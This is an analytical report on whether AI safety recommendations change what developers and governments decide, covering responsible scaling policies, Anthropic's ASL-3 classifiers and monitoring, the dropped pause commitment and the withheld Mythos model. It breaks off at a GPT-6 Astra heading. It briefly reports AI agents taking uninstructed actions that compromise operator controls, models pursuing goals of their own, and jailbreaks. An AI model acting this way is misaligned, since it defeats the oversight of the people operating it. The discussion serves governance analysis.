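# Whether AI safety policy recommendations change what companies and governments decide

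## What counts as changing a decision

AI safety policy recommendations are proposals for limiting the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Researchers, institutes and expert panels write most of them for governments and for the developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These governments and developers are free to refuse. Under President Joe Biden, leading AI companies agreed to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026), though no law required them to keep that promise. In 2025 several companies went further and put additional safeguards on new models before releasing them, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety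 Report*, 2026).

Of the two, only the safeguards look like a changed decision, but the companies might have added them anyway for fear of a lawsuit or a scandal, and the promise might have led to some of the testing. To sort such cases, we need to know what the proposals ask for, how far each one got, and what would count as evidence that it made a difference.

### The measures and the bodies

Five measures recur in the proposals. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to require stricter safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what its thresholds are and which safeguards each one requires. Bengio and colleagues counted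 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Incident reporting means telling an authority about serious failures of an AI system within a set time. In an outside audit, a body independent of the developer tests the developer's models or checks its safety claims.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) carry out long tasks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that evaluates such models. Its American counterpart, in the Department of Commerce, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News in *AP sources* (2026). Under a recent executive order, federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial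 intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Where a recommendation can stop

Suppose a panel of researchers recommends a rule requiring developers to tell a government office within 72 hours if one of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) breaks through the limits its operator set.

The heads of four developers sign the panel's letter. This is endorsement, meaning public support with no rule or budget attached. The proposal may never go further, though the press coverage will still make it look like a success.

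The 72-hour duty is adopted when a developer writes it into its safety framework or a legislature writes it into a statute. The definition of an incident can make the adopted rule narrower than the recommendation. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices in which a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary induced it, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, and they put near-misses in a separate category. A statute that borrowed only the definition of a control incident would therefore exclude both near-misses and actions induced by an adversary. If the panel wanted reports of both, the legislature would have adopted a narrower rule than the panel proposed.

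A statute can be in force for years without being implemented. Implementation requires staff, money and procedures. The developer needs logs that would show a breakout and an employee with the authority to report it, and the government office needs staff to read the reports.

A rule can work as intended without changing any decision. Every report may arrive on time and be filed by an official, while the developer still releases each model on the day it had planned. The decision changes only if, for example, a report leads the developer to delay a release by a month, or leads the office to open an enforcement case it would not otherwise have opened. Even a delayed release may not show that the recommendation had an effect. If the same agent had also been deleting customers' files, the developer would have delayed it even without a panel. Most disputes about influence are about the counterfactual,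 which is what the institution would have done if nobody had made the recommendation.

A legislature makes a decision when it passes a law. If the law would have read differently without a recommendation, the recommendation changed what the government decided, even if no company has yet acted differently. Effects on government decisions and on company decisions therefore need to be assessed separately.

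*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) divides the use of research into six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. Its survey of Canadian social scientists found the main barrier at the first stage, between researchers who passed their results on to practitioners and those who did not. That is hardly the problem for AI safety proposals, since the people who write them often have direct contact with the people they advise. The ladder also fits AI safety poorly in two other ways. First, each stage builds on the one before, whereas a developer can start testing models long before it writes a policy about it, or change its plans because it expects a law that never passes. Second, the study relied on researchers' own reports of how far they had got, including whether their work had influenced anyone's choice.

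### Settling, shifting, justifying

How a recommendation reaches a decision matters as much as how far it gets. The standard account comes from Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, who in 1979 described seven meanings of "using" research. Three kinds of use cover most of what happens to AI safety proposals.

Research can settle a decision when officials lack a piece of information, a study supplies it, and they act on it. Weiss thought this was rare, according to *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, AcaWiki's summary of her article. She thought it required a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear and well supported, arrive while those people are still deciding, and not "run counter to strong political interests". When studies did have a direct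 effect, she found, it was usually on minor and narrow decisions.

A capability threshold can be seen as an attempt to meet Weiss's conditions in advance. The developer names the decision (whether to release), the person who makes it, the information required and the result that would trigger stricter safeguards. A threshold cannot rule out a strong opposing interest, since a release may be worth a great deal of money.

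Research can also slowly change how officials think. Weiss called this enlightenment and believed it was the most common way research has influence. Ideas gradually enter general discussion, and people come to use them without knowing where they came from. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists "dangerous capability thresholds" among practical approaches to reducing severe failures. The foreword is not binding, but it uses a concept that came from safety researchers. Weiss noted that wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way, and that the result could be "endarkenment".

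The remaining use is justification. People who have already made up their minds cite research in support, or an agency commissions a study to deflect criticism. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) describes a ritual version, in which an organisation collects information it has no real intention of taking seriously. A developer would be doing something similar if it fixed a launch date, then ran its evaluations and published them as the grounds for launching. The Council does see some merit in justification, because once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds evidence harder to ignore.

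These categories are hard to apply. The National Research Council concedes that the boundaries between them are unclear, that nobody can observe an official's reasoning, and that officials themselves probably cannot say which kind of use they made of a study. Justification is especially hard to distinguish from influence because both leave the same record, a recommendation followed by a policy that cites it.

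### Five tests of influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have the same problem. Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what is decided. One method it reviews is process tracing, in which a researcher follows a single case step by step from the demand to the outcome. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing does little to confirm it. Finding a "smoking gun" confirms an explanation, but not finding one weakens it only slightly. A "straw in the wind" is weaker than either and only makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but social scientists seldom find any. Five tests apply to AI safety proposals, and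 they differ a good deal in strength.

A recommendation can have caused a developer's policy only if it was made before the developer settled on that policy. Coming first is necessary, but it isn't enough to prove influence. The dates can also mislead, because drafts circulate privately for months before publication. Expert panels often write down what the more careful companies already do, in which case the companies influenced the recommendation.

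One test is whether the adopted text matches the proposal. Almost anyone might write "developers should test their models", so a match at that level is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the text. A match on an unusual detail, such as the panel's own definition of a near-miss, is much stronger evidence. It also matters which parts match. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20 percent of the issues may have won on every issue it cared about. Conversely, an institution can adopt the nine clauses that are easy to follow and leave out the tenth, which is burdensome.

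Evidence that a recommendation changed a decision is stronger if the institution had to assign staff, use computing time or accept weeks of delay to comply. A promise to continue what the institution already does is weak evidence because keeping it requires nothing extra.

*Did the institution act against its immediate interest?* This test is harder to pass than the cost test, because an institution may benefit from what it pays for. An outside audit is expensive, but it can reassure corporate customers and help head off stricter laws. If a developer gives up revenue or a lead over a competitor, with no obvious return in the next year or two, its decision is harder to explain without the recommendation. A recommendation can fail this test and still have influenced the decision, since some good proposals cost little and suit everyone.

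*Does a rival explanation fit as well?* The usual rivals are a public scandal, a competitor's move, a law that was coming anyway, and pressure from the developer's own staff. These don't necessarily rule out the recommendation's influence. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier discusses the political scientist Sherry Zaks's argument that two explanations can both hold. For example, nobody may act on a proposed reporting rule until an accident makes it urgent. The accident then explains why the legislature acted that year, and the proposal explains what it passed.

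The same addendum points to work that replaces these pass-or-fail tests with degrees of probability. The rule is Bayes's theorem in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the proposal had influence ÷ probability of the evidence if it had none)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a panel's proposal influenced a statute are even. If it did, it certainly came first, but suppose there was an 80 percent chance of it coming first even if it had no influence. Learning that it came first then raises the odds of influence only to 1.25 to 1, or about 56 percent. Suppose the statute also repeats the panel's peculiar wording, which is 40 percent likely with influence (drafters rewrite a lot) and 5 percent likely without it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise eightfold to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. Nobody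 has real figures of this kind for AI policy, but the example shows why a distinctive phrase is much stronger evidence than the order of dates.

The tests can be applied to the October 2026 practices on control incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISSI and one of the three agencies, presented the practices as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as ExecutiveGov reports. The practices came after the recommendation and cover the same subject. An obvious rival explanation is that NIST was responding to what the Associated Press calls mounting reports about out-of-control AI agents, although it had already held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May. The plan asked NIST to bring AI incidents into its existing guidance, and NIST did so. The practices are voluntary for developers, so their publication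 alone is no evidence that any company gave anything up, let alone acted against its interest.

### What outsiders cannot see

All five tests depend on records, and the records that would settle most cases are private. Developers, for example, decide on releases in meetings that outsiders do not attend. Dür warns that when lobbying happens in private, researchers using process tracing can find a gap in the causal chain and mistake missing evidence for evidence that there was no influence. Some influence would leave little trace even in a complete archive. A recommendation may only have stopped a bill from getting weaker, or a developer may have dropped a training run early because it expected objections.

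Participants' own accounts are limited evidence of whether a recommendation changed a decision. Lobby groups exaggerate their impact to please their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials tend to insist that nobody influenced them. Their accounts often conflict, which at least gives researchers a reason to doubt them. In AI safety, both sides probably have reason to say that a recommendation changed the decision, even if it didn't, because the institute that proposed it wants to show it had influence and the developer wants a reputation for listening to safety experts.

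Developers also supply much of the evidence on their own compliance. They write the thresholds, run many of the evaluations and choose what to publish, so the tests of cost and interest rely on the party with the most to gain from passing them. Governments are not always more open. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had begun reporting informally to the White House. The information about informal reporting came from two former officials who would not give their names.

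Dür advises combining methods that err in opposite directions. Process tracing tends to miss influence, while comparing the outcome with what a group asked for tends to find too much of it. The case for influence is good if a statute matches a proposal in its unusual details and dated drafts or testimony show that the proposal reached the people who wrote the text. If there is only a match, one can say that the legislature adopted the measure, but not what caused it to do so.

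## Responsible scaling policies at AI companies

A responsible scaling policy is a safety framework in which a developer promises that if a model crosses a capability threshold, it will not proceed until the required safeguards are in place. "Scaling" here means making models more capable by any method. Few AI safety recommendations have spread as far. Twelve companies have published frameworks of this general kind, and laws in California and the European Union now refer to them. It is much harder to show that a company did something because of its policy than to show that it adopted one, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published the first such policy.

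### METR's proposal

The fullest early statement of the idea is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post published on 26 September 2023 by METR, then known as ARC Evals. METR wanted a policy to state what level of dangerous capability would make further scaling unsafe, which protections the developer relies on, and how it would catch early warning signs. The policy should also say whether the developer is prepared to pause if dangerous capabilities emerge before the protections are ready, and how outsiders could tell that it was keeping its word. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and saw them partly as practice for later regulation.

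Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR's post, so the post could not have prompted it. METR could still have influenced the policy earlier, because it was already consulting several parties about such policies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had also helped METR develop and pitch the idea that year. METR's post cites an Anthropic blog post on responsible scaling, and the two organisations probably worked on the idea at the same time and in contact with each other. If so, this is a poor example of outsiders pressing a measure on a reluctant company, since Anthropic helped develop the idea and presumably wanted to adopt it.

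### How the mechanism works

The developer begins by testing the model. An evaluation for biological weapons might check whether the model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory protocol in detail. The tests have to be frequent because a model's abilities grow with further training and better prompting. Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months and called for a safety "buffer" of sixfold scaling, so that the company would have warning before a model became dangerous.

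The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

When a model crosses a threshold, the policy requires a set of safeguards. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. The ASL-3 safeguards consist of a deployment standard, which limits what users can get out of the model, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

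In METR's version of a responsible scaling policy, a developer that cannot stop users from getting help with a bioweapon should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot protect the model's weights should secure them as well as it can, and should stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

The threat of delay is supposed to make the other steps matter. A company that wants to release its next model on time has to start on the safeguards early, so the policy can work without ever delaying a release. This makes the policy's effect hard to observe, because an on-time release could mean that the threat worked or that nobody in the company took it seriously.

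The developer also judges its own models. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody had a method for predicting it with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models appreciably less safe, and it deserves some credit for publishing the list. But it responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval between evaluations to six months.

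### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top". It may well be right, though METR had been talking to several parties and could have influenced all three companies separately.

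The frameworks share a structure but differ in their details, as shown in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI says it would halt further development at Critical if its safeguards were inadequate. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is unusually precise. A model crosses it if OpenAI can achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can keep that up for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and ties them to security levels from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's levels grade how strong an attacker a company could resist.

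At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite the commitments for the principle that a developer should pause if it cannot put the required controls in place. They count twelve signatories that had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

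The summit did not prompt the frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had them. It more likely prompted those at the other nine companies, although some of them may also have expected European law to require a framework eventually. Six more companies signed the same promise but published nothing, and breaking it carried no penalty beyond a mention in studies like this one.

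### The ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that its models could help a novice build a biological weapon, although it had not established that they could.

The deployment standard was aimed at attackers with fairly modest means. It required that people with realistic access and resources be highly unlikely to get consistent help from the model that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block weapons-related content. In the plan Anthropic published in October 2024, the output classifier updates its score as the answer appears. The plan also includes slower monitoring behind the classifiers,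 in which a model that is cheap to run scans for anything suspicious and passes it to a stronger one. Another procedure patches newly discovered "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Vetted customers with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

For the security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, particularly limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large, so these limits would make copying them out slow and give the company more chance to notice a theft.

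Deploying the classifiers took work from many people outside the research team. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap enough to run on every conversation, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and someone had to decide on requests for exemptions. Outside companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Most of the people involved had other priorities, and they did not all agree about what was dangerous. A Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created by the policy, coordinated the work across departments.

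Karnofsky, who advised on much of this, believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection against jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so. Without it, he thinks, some teams would have cared and others would not, and the protection would have been weak because it fails if any one part is neglected. He says there was also an effect after the launch. Anthropic had written a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard, and when someone later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the next update of the report would have to explain the change.

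He has a stake in this question. He helped METR design these policies, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the work on its replacement. His account also suits the replacement, which relies on publicly declared goals without the threat of a pause. If the old policy worked mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly committed to a goal, then dropping the threat makes the policy only slightly less effective.

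Still, his account is specific about who had to do what, and he volunteers a good deal that does not flatter the policy. He is unsure whether protection against this one kind of misuse was worth all the energy it took. He is more doubtful still about security, where he thinks the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. (These doubts helped his argument for rewriting the policy, so they are not pure candour either.)

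The documents also give weaker evidence that the policy changed security. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The standard had required the company to withstand all attackers in the footnote's insider category except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Karnofsky says that people inside the company had disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, and that Anthropic would probably have met the lower bar even without the limits on outgoing data. Part of the gap between the standard and Anthropic's practice therefore closed because Anthropic relaxed the standard.

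The evidence that the policy influenced the classifiers is fairly good. The policy came first, the safeguards match its requirements, and they cost money and annoyed customers. The main rival explanation is that Anthropic would have built something similar anyway to avoid a scandal. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built comparable classifiers. This would show that the policy had wider influence if those companies were following it, but if they were protecting themselves from scandal, Anthropic might have done the same without a policy. It is reasonable to conclude that the policy led to stronger safeguards, probably sooner, and that some safeguards would have existed without it.

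There is no sign that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy delayed a release. Anthropic's own list of the policy's successes includes better safeguards and imitation by others, but no delayed release. The company says that implementing ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that no longer contains the promise, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

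The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ widely. Once models reach the threshold where they could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry do much more and make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model, with security at about RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic presented some of these industry recommendations as its own commitments.

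It did not lower the safeguards already in place, and it added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. In certain circumstances, an outside reviewer must examine these reports.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change, the first of which is that test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

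The political climate was also worse than Anthropic had hoped. In 2023 the company expected that reaching a threshold would provide evidence it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, governments shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and discussions of safety made little progress at the federal level in the United States.

A company may be unable to implement some of the higher-level safeguards on its own. RAND describes its level 5, intended to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

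Karnofsky adds a reason that is more damaging to the old design, which is that he felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. Even so, he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call.

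Two weeks before Anthropic rewrote its policy as Version 3.0, it had to determine whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one, at which AI compresses two years of progress into one.

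To critics, this sequence shows that outsiders should not have relied on the original promise, because Anthropic could revise it whenever it was about to bind. They argue that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Their own concern is about incentives, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would do the same.

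Anthropic had already been loosening the promise. The first version allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could relax them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. METR's original proposal contained a similar exception, but a company that used it was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it needed the exception, so it never had to make that announcement.

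Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the opposite impression. In his view, a company that paused alone today would look alarmist because it could not prove the danger was high, and at least some competitors would see an opportunity. He adds that a fixed promise commits a company to a guess about the future that may be wrong. He thinks it better to revise openly and early than to wait until a model is about to cross the line, which would show other developers that they can scrap commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can change its policy at will, saying that he had pushed for this revision since February 2025.

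Much of this is a concession to the critics on the facts. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, whatever its wording. If he is right, the last step of the mechanism never had much force. The critics have the stronger argument about the pause, because the company removed that safeguard before ever using it. But Karnofsky has a point about ASL-3, which Anthropic built anyway. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively but came to think it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour.

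It is not yet clear whether public goals can replace the threat of a pause. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Starting projects and writing a report are much easier than building the ASL-3 classifiers.

Later revisions have not restored the commitment. Version 3.1, of 2 April, states more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic still says of its recommendations to the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

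### What the frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic's policy was stronger than most, even with its exceptions. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and sets limits, applies safeguards, and governs the whole process. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one it meets to the highest standard.

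| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
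| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding, as the study acknowledges. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. But a company that adopted the best provision any company already has on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent.

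The scores rate the text of the policies and are weak evidence of how companies behave. For example, xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the rewrite. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

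Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on the promise to stop, at 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. xAI's commitment was that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain conditions. No framework came close to setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Without such a standard, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promise, or for the company to prove that it has.

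Some commitments became vaguer while the study was under way. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the three internal councils named as responsible for oversight with an "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that weaker wording need not mean weaker practice, but these companies did not explain the changes clearly. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published long justifications for dropping its pause commitment.

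### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several frameworks make a company's duties depend on what other companies do. Google DeepMind assesses its Critical Capability Levels relative to widely available models, and its newer framework lets it weigh how much risk a release would add to the risk competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matches a dangerous competitor would not cross it. OpenAI also allows itself to judge its safeguards against those of its rivals.

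There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a company drop a safeguard if a competitor is about to release a comparable model without it. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint may do little good, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. The clauses become a problem when every developer has one. Suppose two developers each promise an expensive safeguard. Both can keep it, but if each expects the other to drop it, both can do so without breaking their word, which is the outcome their policies were written to prevent.

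Anthropic's earlier policy started from a high level of safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the competitor-related commitments in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic starts lower and raises its safeguards if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. This could raise standards, but it requires Anthropic to know what its competitors are doing, which Karnofsky himself says is very hard, especially for models that a company uses only internally. Two developers with such clauses could each wait indefinitely for evidence about the other.

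### The July 2026 index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. Some cited competitors' conduct. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic reverse the change to its pause commitment. They were also still urging Mistral, which had signed at Seoul, to publish a full framework.

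The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members of the panel share its concerns. But the finding that Anthropic and Google DeepMind retreated does not depend on the panel's judgement. Anthropic announced its change and defended it at length, and the SaferAI study sets out Google DeepMind's old and new wording. The published findings on OpenAI and Meta are less detailed, so the case that they retreated depends more on the panel's judgement.

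The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited the higher response rate as a sign that they care, though answering a survey takes little effort. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the releases that developers restricted or cancelled later in the year.

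## Test results and decisions to release AI models

At least three times in 2026, a developer tested a leading model and then held it back or restricted it. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it generally. OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August and released it in September with the strongest cyber functions unavailable to most users. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. If capability evaluations change what companies release, the effect should be visible in these cases. Whether a safety framework required each response, or the company would have done the same without one, is a separate question.

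### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected the model to be unusually capable because of early signs in training. Before letting staff use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff got access on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced its scaling policy. In testing, the model could independently find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model on 7 April, gives these abilities as the main reason for withholding it from general sale.

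The same abilities help defenders, who can repair a flaw once they know about it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It offered it to roughly 50 organisations at first and 200 from 2 June, according to Mondaq.

No written rule required Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. A footnote in the system card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from models pursuing goals of their own, and from automated research. It dealt with cyberattacks separately. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and thought the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone.

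The policy arguably failed here, since it set no threshold for the danger that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy is meant for other catastrophes and that the company used its judgement about this one. Either way, the policy deserves little direct credit for the decision. It may deserve some indirect credit, because years of testing under it left Anthropic with staff who were used to looking for dangerous abilities. But a company that hopes to sell a model for cyber defence has reason to test how well the model can break into computer systems even without the policy.

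Because of the decision, Anthropic did not sell its best model to the general public for about two months. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that anyone could buy, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. An Anthropic product manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the public version, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

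Sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Gizmodo relayed the complaint that AI companies talk up a model's dangers to advertise its power, and recalled that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The newsletter writer thezvi replies in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was acting on a general worry about an unfamiliar technology, whereas Anthropic was specifically worried that releasing its model would let anyone with a credit card obtain working attacks on almost all major software. That seems right. Anthropic no doubt welcomed the publicity, but its partners could check for themselves whether the flaws were real.

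Fear of liability could also explain Anthropic's decision, since victims of an attack carried out with Mythos would have blamed the company. Government pressure explains it less well. President Trump's executive order on early government access to such models came two months later and is voluntary, and Mondaq credits Mythos with helping to change the administration's approach. The company's decision seems to have influenced the government more than the government influenced the decision.

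### GPT-6 Astra

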